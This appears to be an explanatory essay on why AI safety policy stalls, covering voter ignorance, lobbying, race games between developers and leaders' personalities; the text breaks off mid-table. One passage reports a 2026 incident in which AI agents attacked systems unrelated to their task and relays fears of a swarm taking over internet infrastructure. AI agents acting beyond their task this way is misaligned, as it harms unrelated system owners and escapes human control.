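# Political and cognitive obstacles to AI safety policy: leaders' incentives, public misperception and social pressure

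## The gap between wanting AI rules and having them

AI safety policy consists of the laws, agreements and official oversight meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Such harms include AI helping someone make a biological weapon, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) breaking into networks without being told to, and people losing control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many who fear these outcomes also expect governments to act too late. Some blame the kind of person who wins power. Others think voters and officials misjudge the danger, or suspect that many people see it but keep quiet. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have studied these mechanisms for decades, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI.

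In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The leaders of AI companies sound even more alarmed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, in 2025 put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer xAI, spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". One might expect public worry and the industry's own warnings to produce a law fairly quickly.

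Americans who want AI rules mostly do not have them. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and one of the two sponsors of a leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is still rewriting it. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents; similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Company heads signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September, but it is a voluntary framework, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

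Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development* that people use "regulating AI" to mean two different things: rules on how people use AI, in hiring or policing for instance, and rules on how companies develop more capable models. Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks American discontent is overwhelmingly about use, whereas AI safety policy is mostly about development. If so, a voter could badly want AI rules without wanting the missing rules on development. Koonin offers no survey data for this claim, however, and AP describes a public that overwhelmingly wants government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

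Before the EU passed its AI Act, an academic writing in Just Security, a law and policy site, suspected that the largest companies ask for regulation partly because rules favorable to them would raise their rivals' costs. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. A self-interested warning can still be true, but it is weaker evidence than a disinterested one.

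### What the policy asks of governments

Under most proposals, governments would find out what developers are building, have someone independent check it, and be able to stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei also wants limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and some control over the pace of the whole field. A government can legislate for much of this on its own. For example, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law covers any model that operates in the state and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, wherever its developer is headquartered.

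Slowing down is harder to do alone. If one company holds back a model for three months of extra testing, it loses customers to its rivals, whose models remain as dangerous as before. The company bears all the losses from its delay but removes only part of the danger. Countries face the same problem when slowing down would mean losing military advantage. Some AI safety policy therefore has to be coordinated, meaning that several companies or countries make binding commitments together.

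*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sorts measures by whose cooperation they require. A company can decide on its own to let in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has. Shared limits on the rate of progress require the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries, and some such agreements raise legal difficulties unless governments help. A worldwide limit also requires the cooperation of authoritarian governments and a way to check that they comply.

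Few binding international rules on AI exist. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in New Delhi supporting secure and trustworthy AI, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Common Dreams quoted White House adviser Michael Kratsios as telling the same summit that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". Even a good argument that a treaty with China would fail is not by itself an argument against domestic rules, such as a reporting law in Illinois.

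### Four explanations of one vote

Incentives, cognitive error, social pressure and reasoned disagreement can each prevent a law from passing, and people who complain about inaction on AI often fail to distinguish between them.

Ellen Marsh, an invented member of the US House of Representatives, votes against a bill on AI testing. The bill would make the largest developers submit each new model to outside testers and wait for the results before using that model to help build the next one.

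Perhaps Marsh fully believes the warnings and votes no anyway because of her incentives. A data center pays a good share of the property tax in her district. A super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, has signaled that it might support her opponent. And if the bill works, voters won't credit her for preventing a catastrophe they never saw. This Marsh would vote yes on a secret ballot. Real incentives can be pettier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

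Or perhaps Marsh would give up her seat to prevent a disaster, but does not think one is coming. She tried a chatbot in 2023, it invented a mayor for her home town, and she has thought of AI as a gadget ever since. This is a cognitive error that a good briefing might correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, give some real examples in *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. An adviser told them in June 2025 that Congress generally did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. These are anecdotes from campaigners, and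 as of December 2026 they are well over a year old.

In a third version, Marsh is privately frightened but says nothing. Colleagues roll their eyes at talk of human extinction, and she does not want to be known as the member who believes in killer robots. She takes their silence to mean they aren't worried, but forty of them may share her fear and be misreading each other's silence in the same way. Learning what her colleagues really think would change this Marsh's vote.

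Finally, Marsh may understand the risk as well as anyone, feel no pressure, and still judge that the bill would do more harm than good. She may think that Chinese developers would not wait for American testers, that the delay would hold back medical uses, and that the money would be better spent defending hospitals against cyberattack. Secrecy, briefings and frank talks with colleagues would not change her vote, but a better bill or new evidence about the danger might.

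The roll call looks the same in all four cases, so counting no votes cannot show which explanation is right. The difference matters because the remedies differ. Campaign finance reform won't help if Marsh misunderstands the technology, nor will another frightening briefing if Marsh is already frightened.

Real officials' motives are also less clear-cut than Marsh's. Someone whose donors dislike a bill may come to believe sincerely that the risk is small. Economists call one form of this rational irrationality, which means keeping a comforting or convenient false belief because being wrong does the believer almost no harm. It is partly a problem of incentives and partly one of error. A paid advocate can also be right. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 panel on preemption, where a national law overrides state laws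 on the same subject. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, argued there that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small firms. His employers have an obvious stake in the question, but small firms may well struggle with fifty sets of rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that a proposed three-year bar on state rules was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His argument is also reasoned, though he would like to keep his power to legislate.

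Bad incentives, error and social pressure can also lead lawmakers to support AI rules. A lawmaker can overestimate a risk, try to please frightened voters or go along with alarmed friends. Anyone who attributes all opposition to these causes and all support to good judgment has already assumed that the rules are right.

### The case for disagreeing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give one detailed account of what Marsh's fourth version might look like. They sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capable AI and social change. They say many AI chief executives take the power seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, as when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Some of the industry's fiercest critics, they say, do the same and put their effort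 into slowing AI. A second camp recognizes the bottlenecks but wants to protect existing professions and institutions from change. The three researchers want to take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and find few people who do.

The argument is roughly that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but society will change more slowly because its pace depends more on people and organizations. For instance, AI may well find drug candidates faster, but they will then wait years for clinical trials. Highly capable models will also be widely available, so a policy that relies on controlling only a few developers leaves much uncovered. Alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) is therefore one defense among many, and the most neglected is resilience, society's capacity to withstand attacks and accidents.

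This argument accepts that AI will last. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of the view by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The argument also leaves room for rules. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, and they want serious reform of public institutions. If Marsh agreed with them, that might mean opposing a cap on AI development but still voting for many other AI bills.

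The weak point, if there is one, is that some harms may bypass the bottlenecks. A hospital may need years to adopt a new diagnostic tool, but an intruder could take its records in one night. Amodei worries about this kind of harm. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably reply that this is why hospitals need better defenses.

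The central question is whether defenses can improve as fast as attacks, which depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. Amodei says AI has sped it up drastically since about the summer of 2026. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Both observations could be correct if much of the work of building AI has easily checked results.

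Koonin opposes strict regulation for different reasons, more to do with other countries. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but they cannot easily tell whether a data center is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. States keep agreements only when they require little sacrifice, and a lasting limit on AI would require oncologists, farmers and others to give up things they already find useful. On this view, rules that slow only the West would give the lead to less accountable governments.

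The claim about inspection is the most open to challenge. The academic in Just Security thought computing hardware attractive to regulate because it is physical. Koonin also mentions a Hoover colleague, the historian Niall Ferguson, who looked at the same nuclear history and concluded that the United States and China should move quickly to AI arms control.

Even if Koonin is right, the argument applies to attempts to control AI development worldwide, not to all regulation. For companies operating in the United States, Koonin recommends compulsory records of safety tests and incidents, open to a government body. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a free-market think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Amodei calls for a slowdown but thinks a pause is both infeasible and undesirable. Reasoned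 disagreement can explain the lack of a treaty or moratorium much more easily than it can explain why Congress has not passed a reporting requirement.

### When inaction counts as political failure

Government inaction on a risk is a political failure only if a credible warning existed, a response with acceptable drawbacks was available, and the government did not take it in time. Leaving a risk alone is not a failure if nobody could have known about it or if every remedy would have been worse than the harm.

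Hindsight distorts how people judge each condition. After a disaster, they remember the one accurate warning and forget the false alarms that reached the same officials that month. When no disaster follows, the warning looks foolish, even if it prompted the precautions that prevented one. The fair test is what a competent official could have concluded from the information available at the time.

Whether the cost is acceptable is just as hard to judge. After a catastrophe, almost any precaution seems worth taking, but nobody can observe the losses it would have caused, some of which would have been human lives. Even in the essay where he calls for a slowdown, Amodei mentions a father who died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. What counts as acceptable also depends on who bears the losses, so two honest people can agree on every fact and still disagree about this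 condition.

Timing is another obstacle. Half a century ago, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology, which the academic in Just Security applies to AI. Early on, control is easy, but too little is known about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. The deadline for acting falls somewhere in between, and people usually recognize it only after it has passed. A pause can also come too early. Amodei thinks one made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones, but that slowing down makes sense now. A supporter of the 2023 proposal could answer that governments might have spent those three years hiring inspectors and drafting laws.

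Whether this third condition holds for AI is still unknown. No catastrophe has occurred, so as of December 2026 one can show that governments have been slow, but not yet that they have been too slow.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method can distinguish between the four explanations. A theoretical model can show that a selfish voter or leader would benefit from ignoring a shared danger, but not how many voters and leaders are selfish. Data on personality and careers can help show whether unusual people reach high office, but showing that their traits then change policy takes further evidence. Experiments are better at isolating causes because a researcher can change one fact and see how the answers change, but politicians risk nothing by giving bold answers on a questionnaire.

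Surveys record people's stated opinions, which may be a poor guide to the issues they vote on. Election results record actual votes, but each vote reflects many issues at once. Studies of silence compare what people think with what they believe others think, so they can detect people who stay quiet because they misjudge others' views, whom an ordinary poll would miss. Lobbying records don't show whether a donation changed a lawmaker's mind or went to one who already agreed.

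California has adopted AI rules, and any of these theories that implies governments never act has to account for that. Histories of earlier technologies let us follow a danger from first warning to final outcome, but there are few of them, and writers tend to choose the ones that ended badly. Most of the evidence about AI itself comes from the United States and Britain. We can learn a fair amount from it about Ellen Marsh, but very little about an official in Beijing, who doesn't face primary elections.

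## Theoretical arguments: why voters and leaders may neglect a shared risk

A society can neglect a danger that threatens all its members even if none of them is stupid or wicked. Economists and political scientists have built several models of how this could happen, each starting from assumptions about what people want and know and working out what they would do. These models show that neglect is possible, but they don't measure how common it is.

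### Voters with little reason to learn

The best-known argument dates from 1957, when the economist Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Learning about politics takes time, even when the information is free.
2. What a voter gains from learning is a better choice of party, and that choice affects who governs only if the election turns on a single vote.
3. In a large electorate, this almost never happens.
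4. So for most people, learning costs more than it returns.

The result is rational ignorance, which means not learning about an issue because the effort outweighs the likely benefit to the learner. Downs allowed for exceptions, such as people who enjoy politics or hope to sway other people's votes. Most citizens would benefit if the whole electorate were well informed, but each gets that benefit whether or not they inform themselves. With other shared goods, such as national defense, people solve this problem by letting the government make everyone pay. Downs thought this would not work for political knowledge, partly because nobody can easily measure it or agree on how much each citizen should have.

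A single voter has a very small chance of deciding a US presidential election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated this chance for 2008 using polls from a week before the election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance of a tie there. The average was 1 in 60 million, and in the four most favorable states the chance was about 1 in 10 million. Eight years later, Gelman (2016) put the odds at about 1 in 2 million in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and at almost zero in Wyoming.

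At the average chance of casting the deciding vote in 2008, a voter who would gain $10,000 from the right result can expect to gain about $0.0002 by voting for it. The time it takes to glance at a headline is worth more than that. Voters do know little about politics. Caplan, in *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, cites figures from the 1990s in which 46% of American adults could name their member of Congress. If that still holds, most of Ellen Marsh's constituents could not name her, let alone say how she voted on AI testing.

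In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (Cato Unbound, 2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argues that voters are ignorant but did not choose to be. He reasons that people can decide learning isn't worth the trouble only if they know how little one vote counts, but 70% of American voters think their individual votes "really matter". Four months before the 2012 election, 90% of respondents in a Pew poll thought they already knew enough about Barack Obama to decide how to vote. Friedman concludes that people think society is simple and don't realize how much they don't know.

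Ilya Somin, the law professor whose book Friedman was criticizing, answered in Cato Unbound's *Why (Most) Political Ignorance is Rational and Why it Matters* (2013) that people can follow the logic of rational ignorance intuitively without having heard of the theory. In his account, a modest sense of duty is enough to make people vote, which takes little time, but not enough to make them read many policy papers. This explains how much effort people make, but it does less to explain why they feel so well informed, and Friedman seems to have the stronger argument on that point.

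The disagreement matters for AI because it affects whom a demonstration can persuade. A good demonstration might change the mind of someone who thinks of AI as a gadget and may never have considered whether to learn more. It won't reach people who have sensibly decided not to learn about the subject, because they won't attend.

### What caring about others changes

A vote is worth far more if the voter cares about other people. Suppose the better candidate's AI policy would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, or $33 billion in total. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of securing that policy is then worth about $550. The benefit could be a lower risk of death rather than cash. If people value their lives at $10 million, a policy that cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would be worth $100 to each person.

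This value doesn't vanish in larger countries either. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, relays a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. In a single-level election that isn't a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The proof assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak.

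As a rough example, suppose 10 million people vote and the underdog has a 20% chance of winning. That 20% is spread over about 5 million possible winning vote totals. If the probability distribution of the underdog's vote total has a single peak, on the favorite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any one of those winning totals. The probability of a tie is therefore at least 20% divided by 5 million, or 1 in 25 million. Doubling the electorate halves this minimum but also doubles the number of people who stand to benefit.

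So a public-spirited citizen has a good reason to vote, and to take some care over it, but much less reason to become well informed. Suppose twenty hours of reading about AI policy would raise the chance of picking the better candidate from 60% to 65%. Those five percentage points are worth 5% of $550, or $27.50, which is less than $1.40 an hour. This illustrates the claim in *Knowledge about Ignorance* (Somin, 2006) that it is often rational to vote but irrational to become well informed.

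Altruists also vote for whatever they believe will help, so an altruist who is wrong about AI may support a harmful policy. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), which reposts an argument by Gelman, concedes that the social benefit people perceive can determine their votes even if they perceive it inaccurately.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Voter ignorance may be harmless if uninformed voters' errors are random. Suppose 10% of voters are well informed and the other 90% choose between two candidates by tossing a coin. In a large electorate, the coin-tossers split almost evenly, giving each candidate about 45% of the total vote, so whoever wins most of the informed voters wins the election. Political economists call this the miracle of aggregation.

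Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, replies in *Majorities Against Utility* (2008) that voters' errors tend to be systematic, and so compound. Even a small lean among uninformed voters can then decide an election. If 90% of voters are uninformed and 55% of them prefer one candidate, that candidate starts with 49.5% of the total vote and wins even if nine in ten informed voters are opposed. As evidence of systematic error, Caplan cites a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists and 1,510 members of the American public the same questions. Their answers differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. This shows bias among the public only if the economists were mostly right. Caplan defends that assumption by showing that neither the economists' incomes nor their politics explain the gap.

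Rational ignorance can't easily explain such errors, because people who merely lacked information should be unsure of themselves and wrong in all directions. Caplan instead proposes rational irrationality, in which people indulge a comforting error when it has little consequence for them. A surgeon might like to believe that drinking before an operation is harmless, but acting on that belief would risk lawsuits. The same surgeon faces no such penalty for being wrong about trade policy.

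Caplan gives a worked example. A protectionist policy would leave every voter $1,000 worse off, but each gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing in it. If *p* is the chance that one vote decides the matter, the false belief pays as long as

−$1,000 × *p* + $10 > 0,

which is true whenever *p* is below 1%. Everyone therefore believes in the policy and votes for it, and everyone ends up $990 worse off. For an AI catastrophe, one could replace the $1,000 with the voter's own life, valued at $10 million, and set *p* at 1 in 60 million. A false belief that AI is safe then costs the voter about 17 cents. Many people would pay that to avoid an unpleasant thought.

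Friedman objects to this theory too. In *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he suggests that economists such as Caplan assume their arguments are widely known, so they look for a motive when people don't accept them. But people don't need a motive to ignore an argument they have never heard. Much of the public has probably never heard the arguments about AI safety, which are newer and less familiar than the case for free trade.

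A more basic difficulty is that Caplan's theory of rational irrationality gives a reason to expect careless opinions about AI, but not necessarily complacent ones, because it isn't obvious which belief is the comfortable one. It is pleasant to think that everything will be fine, but some people enjoy dread or like being the one who saw it coming. In the 1996 survey, the public worried more than economists did about technology destroying jobs, trusted markets less and took a gloomier view of the future. Voters with those leanings might well demand too much AI regulation.

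### Shareholders, employees and leaders

The same reasoning applies to anyone whose choices barely affect the danger. Someone with a few Nvidia shares gains a little from the growth of AI, and selling the shares would not slow that growth. Such a person may accept even a weak reason for dismissing the risk.

An engineer at an AI company has more influence. Suppose one engineer's work adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. If the engineer values their own life at $10 million, their expected personal loss is $100, which is trivial next to their salary. Across 8 billion people, the same increase amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Ignoring the risk is rational only for an engineer who doesn't care much about other people. The engineer's true contribution to the risk is smaller if someone else would otherwise take the job and do the same work.

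The argument from negligible influence does not apply to a president or the head of a leading developer, whose decisions can change the outcome, so neglect by leaders needs another explanation. Leaders may sincerely share the public's mistakes. Caplan argues in *The Logic of Collective Belief* that competition for votes selects for politicians with the same biases as voters. Leaders may also see the danger clearly and accept it for money or power, or elections may punish them for dealing with it.

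### Prevention that nobody sees

National Review's *Why We're So Bad at Preparing for Disasters* (2020) points out that voters see their tax bill but not the losses that prevention averted. Leaders who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to leave the danger to their successors.

If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in a four-year term is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. In the other 92% of terms no disaster happens, and an incumbent who ignored the danger looks as good as one who worked hard on it. It would take 35 years for the chance of at least one disaster to pass 50%.

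Now suppose a prevention program cuts the yearly chance to 1%. The four-year chance falls from 7.8% to 3.9%, so the program prevents a disaster in about one term in 26, and even then voters see only an ordinary four years. If the necessary taxes lower the incumbent's vote share by one percentage point, and a disaster would lower it by 20, the program saves the incumbent about 0.8 points on average and loses them one. An incumbent who cared only about votes would skip it. If a disaster would lower the vote share by 30 points, the same incumbent would fund the program. The argument therefore depends heavily on how harshly voters punish a leader who failed to prepare.

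Better-informed voters might not solve the problem. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) model fully rational voters who are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters. These voters still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more. Politicians know their own motives but voters do not, so voters might suspect that a large prevention budget is a gift to favored contractors even when it reflects foresight. Gailmard and Patty prove that such a trap can exist, but not that any particular government is in one.

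Researchers disagree about whether voters ignore prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes a study in which 69% of Americans preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief.

For AI, the weakest assumption is probably that the yearly chance of disaster stays at 2%. If it began at 2% and doubled every year, the chance of a disaster during a four-year term would be 27%. A leader who shared Amodei's fear of a swarm of AI agents would expect trouble before the next election. Voters could also learn of the danger from smaller accidents before the worst happened, which is seldom possible with a once-in-fifty-years flood.

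### Large losses for a few, small gains for many

Suppose a testing rule would cost five AI developers $2 billion each and bring 330 million Americans a benefit worth $40 each. The country would gain $13.2 billion and lose $10 billion. Yet the developers would hire lobbyists to stop the rule, since each could sensibly spend many millions of dollars to avoid a $2 billion loss. Few citizens would give up an afternoon for $40, and most would never hear of the rule.

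Downs used similar reasoning to explain tariffs. People usually earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on many things, so they have more reason to lobby as producers than as consumers.

In AI, such interests grow stronger over time. Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between policymakers and a new interest group. Policymakers learn what the technology does largely by watching people use it, so their learning depends on the industry growing. As it grows, the industry gains political power through money, the votes of its workers and suppliers, their spread across electoral districts and any public sympathy. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be able to block them. Callander's argument therefore implies that late control may be politically impossible, not just slow and expensive as in Collingridge's dilemma.

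The economist Donald Wittman doubts that concentrated interests win so reliably. Politicians can bundle many small favors into one bill and abolish them together, and Caplan notes that the US did something like this when it closed military bases after the Cold War. This remedy is less useful for AI safety, which is one big issue. A better objection may be that citizens who feared for their lives would value their stake at far more than $40. Still, each could leave the letter-writing to others and enjoy the same protection, so this objection only partly weakens the model.

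The industry may also be divided. Callander expects the first companies in a market to lobby against later ones, for instance by seeking technical standards that favor their own approach. If so, strong industry influence could lead to rules that protect the early companies rather than to an absence of rules.

Caplan thinks special interests get too much of the blame for bad policies, because many of those policies are popular. On AI, though, most Americans think development is moving too fast, and Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. This fits concentrated interests better than voter complacency, since polls should show little demand for AI rules if complacent voters were the main obstacle. But it would also fit if people wanted AI rules but voted on other issues.

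### The race

A company or government might fail to slow down even if nobody lobbied it, so lobbying can't be the only cause. The heads of two rival developers may both want more time for safety work and still not take it.

Suppose two developers, or two countries, can each either race toward superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, they reach it safely and share the gains, worth 60 to each. If either races, people may lose control of the technology, in which case both get 0. If people keep control, the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. A lone racer always wins. If both race, each wins half the time, so each gets 60 on average, before accounting for the risk of losing control.

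The table gives the average payoffs for two levels of risk, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | A's choice | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| 10% | A races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |
| 50% | A holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| 50% | A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

When the risk is 10%, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 90 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if B races. B faces the same numbers, so both race and get 54, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help by itself, since each side would gain by breaking it.

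When the risk is 50%, racing against a rival who holds back brings in only 50, so A would rather hold back too. But if B races, A should race as well, because 30 beats 10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who run after a hare if they doubt each other. With these payoffs, A should hold back only if it believes the chance that B will do the same is above two in three. Inspections and frank talks could be enough to bring about mutual restraint here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they would have to be backed by penalties.

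The game changes from one to the other at a risk of 40%, where a lone racer's average payoff drops to 60. Other payoffs would change the threshold. The players act on the risk they believe in. If A puts it at 10% and B at 50%, A races regardless, and B, knowing this, races too. Convincing only the more cautious side of the danger therefore does not prevent the race.

act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, a blog post about artificial general intelligence, argues that this race is unusually hard to escape. Overfishing also begins as a prisoner's dilemma, but the fish run out. Everyone can see the damage, the prize for cheating shrinks, and fleets that meet year after year can punish cheats. An AI developer's lead doesn't run out in this way, rivals can't easily see each other's safety failures, and the first to superintelligence may win for good. The post grants that the prize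 may be illusory, since racing makes it harder to keep control of whatever one builds. If both sides came to believe that, the game would move toward a stag hunt.

The assumption of a single, final round is questionable. Developers release new models several times a year, hire each other's staff and can respond to what a rival did last time. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players care enough about later rounds and can tell who cheated. The model also leaves out the government. In the 10% case, a penalty of 40 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Downs described the same device for national defense, where people agree to let a central authority coerce them all. This can work for two companies in one country, but no central authority can impose such a penalty on both the United States and China.

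### Would the same incentives spoil regulation?

Someone could accept all these arguments and still oppose AI regulation, on the grounds that government involvement could make AI more dangerous. The same careless voters, short-sighted leaders and powerful lobbies would shape the rules. Officials might focus on visible embarrassments, such as a chatbot that insults people, and neglect rarer but much worse harms. The largest developers might help write a licensing system that keeps out safer rivals. Governments that want AI for their armed forces might speed up the race they were supposed to slow.

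In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Caplan argues that even where free markets do a mediocre job, the relevant question is whether the regulation that appeals to the majority would do better, not whether wise and well-meaning regulation would.

That test is fair, but it also applies to unregulated companies. Caplan trusts people more as consumers than as voters because consumers bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A company that lost control of a dangerous model would bear only a small part of the harm, and people who never bought anything from it would bear the rest. By Caplan's reasoning, its executives can then hold false beliefs about safety with almost as little consequence to themselves as a voter who holds false beliefs about trade. Caplan compares careless voting to pollution, which he says economists usually want to tax.

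Whether captured rules would be worse than none depends on the type of rule. If lobbyists weaken a law that requires companies to report accidents, the public ends up roughly where it started, but with some extra paperwork for companies. A captured licensing system could do real harm by shutting out competitors and leading people to believe that the government has the problem under control. The objection is therefore stronger against licensing than against reporting requirements.

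Callander suggests ways to reduce the danger of capture. Legislators could create an agency dedicated to AI, or clearly assign the job to an existing one, so that companies can't choose the most lenient regulator. They could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. Callander thinks these steps get harder the longer policymakers wait, so anyone who fears capture has a reason to want the agency set up early. But an early agency would know less about the technology and depend more on the companies to explain it.

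## Personality and career data: who reaches high office

Each of the four versions of Ellen Marsh acts as plenty of decent people would in her place. She worries about donors, misjudges a technology, keeps quiet or honestly disagrees. Some people who despair of politicians suspect a worse problem, called adverse selection of leaders, in which the contest for power favors people with traits that make them worse at using it.

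Leaders' harmful traits can explain weak AI safety policy only if people with those traits seek power more often than others do, win it more often, and their traits then affect policy. Any of these conditions can fail. A ruthless person may prefer banking to politics, lose an election because voters notice the ruthlessness, or win a seat and vote exactly as the party asks.

In studying who reaches high office, psychologists have focused most on narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration), psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends). Some researchers add sadism to these dark traits. People have the traits to varying degrees, and studies of politicians mostly concern levels well within the normal range.

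Even strong selection could leave most politicians fairly ordinary. Suppose 2% of adults have dangerously high levels of these traits, and that they are three times as likely as other people to run for office and twice as likely to win if they run. They would then make up about 6% of candidates and 11% of winners. In a legislature, 11% of members could not block a popular bill on their own. A presidency has only one holder, so an 11% chance that the holder is dangerous would be much more alarming.

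### Notorious cases

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are a cause for concern, starting with Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torture, Mao enjoyed watching torture, and Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed. All three built personality cults. Althaus and Baumann also cite Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot, Ceaușescu and others, and suggest that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders generally.

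Althaus and Baumann argue that a malevolent head of an AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, because psychopathy tends to go with extreme risk-taking. Malevolent leaders might also make threats more readily and worsen an arms race. In the worst case, one who controlled a sufficiently powerful AI could rule permanently. Althaus and Baumann concede that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to broader dangers such as great-power war is "fairly weak".

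Dead leaders are difficult to diagnose because they can't complete personality questionnaires. Descriptions of their character may also be biased by what they did. Most people who have described Stalin's character, for example, already knew about the purges. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians and journalists may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

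Choosing only notorious cases is a separate problem, because a list of murderous dictators with dark traits doesn't show how many leaders with the same traits governed unremarkably, or how many kind leaders caused disasters by mistake. Finding out would require ratings of all leaders by people who did not know how each one's rule turned out. Althaus and Baumann mention some autocrats who seem to have been more benevolent and to have governed better, such as Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, but hindsight affects those judgments too.

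The claim that such people seek power is also partly true by definition, because Althaus and Baumann describe both narcissism and Machiavellianism as including an obsession with power. They also argue that the most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide their traits. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a leader who seems kind may be pretending.

Stalin and Mao never had to win a free election. Althaus and Baumann think that revolutions and instability help malevolent people gain power, and that democracies probably choose more trustworthy leaders. Their examples are therefore a better guide to dictatorships than to the US Congress.

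### What wins votes

Nai (2019), in *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, tested whether personality is associated with success in elections. The sample was 122 leading candidates, including Angela Merkel, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, in 55 national elections between June 2016 and March 2018. After each election, Nai asked academics who study that country's politics to rate the candidates. In all, 1,022 replied, about six per candidate.

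The experts scored every candidate from 0 to 4 on eight traits by judging two statements for each trait. Besides the three dark traits, Nai measured the "Big Five", a standard description of personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. A statistical model estimated how vote share varied with each trait among candidates who were alike on the other seven. It also adjusted for incumbency, age, gender, ideology, the tone of the campaign and the electoral system, among other things.

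The table gives the main results. The p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if the trait had no connection with votes.

| Trait | Difference in vote share for one extra point on the trait (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | +5.7 | 0.012 |
| Openness | +4.3 | 0.054 |
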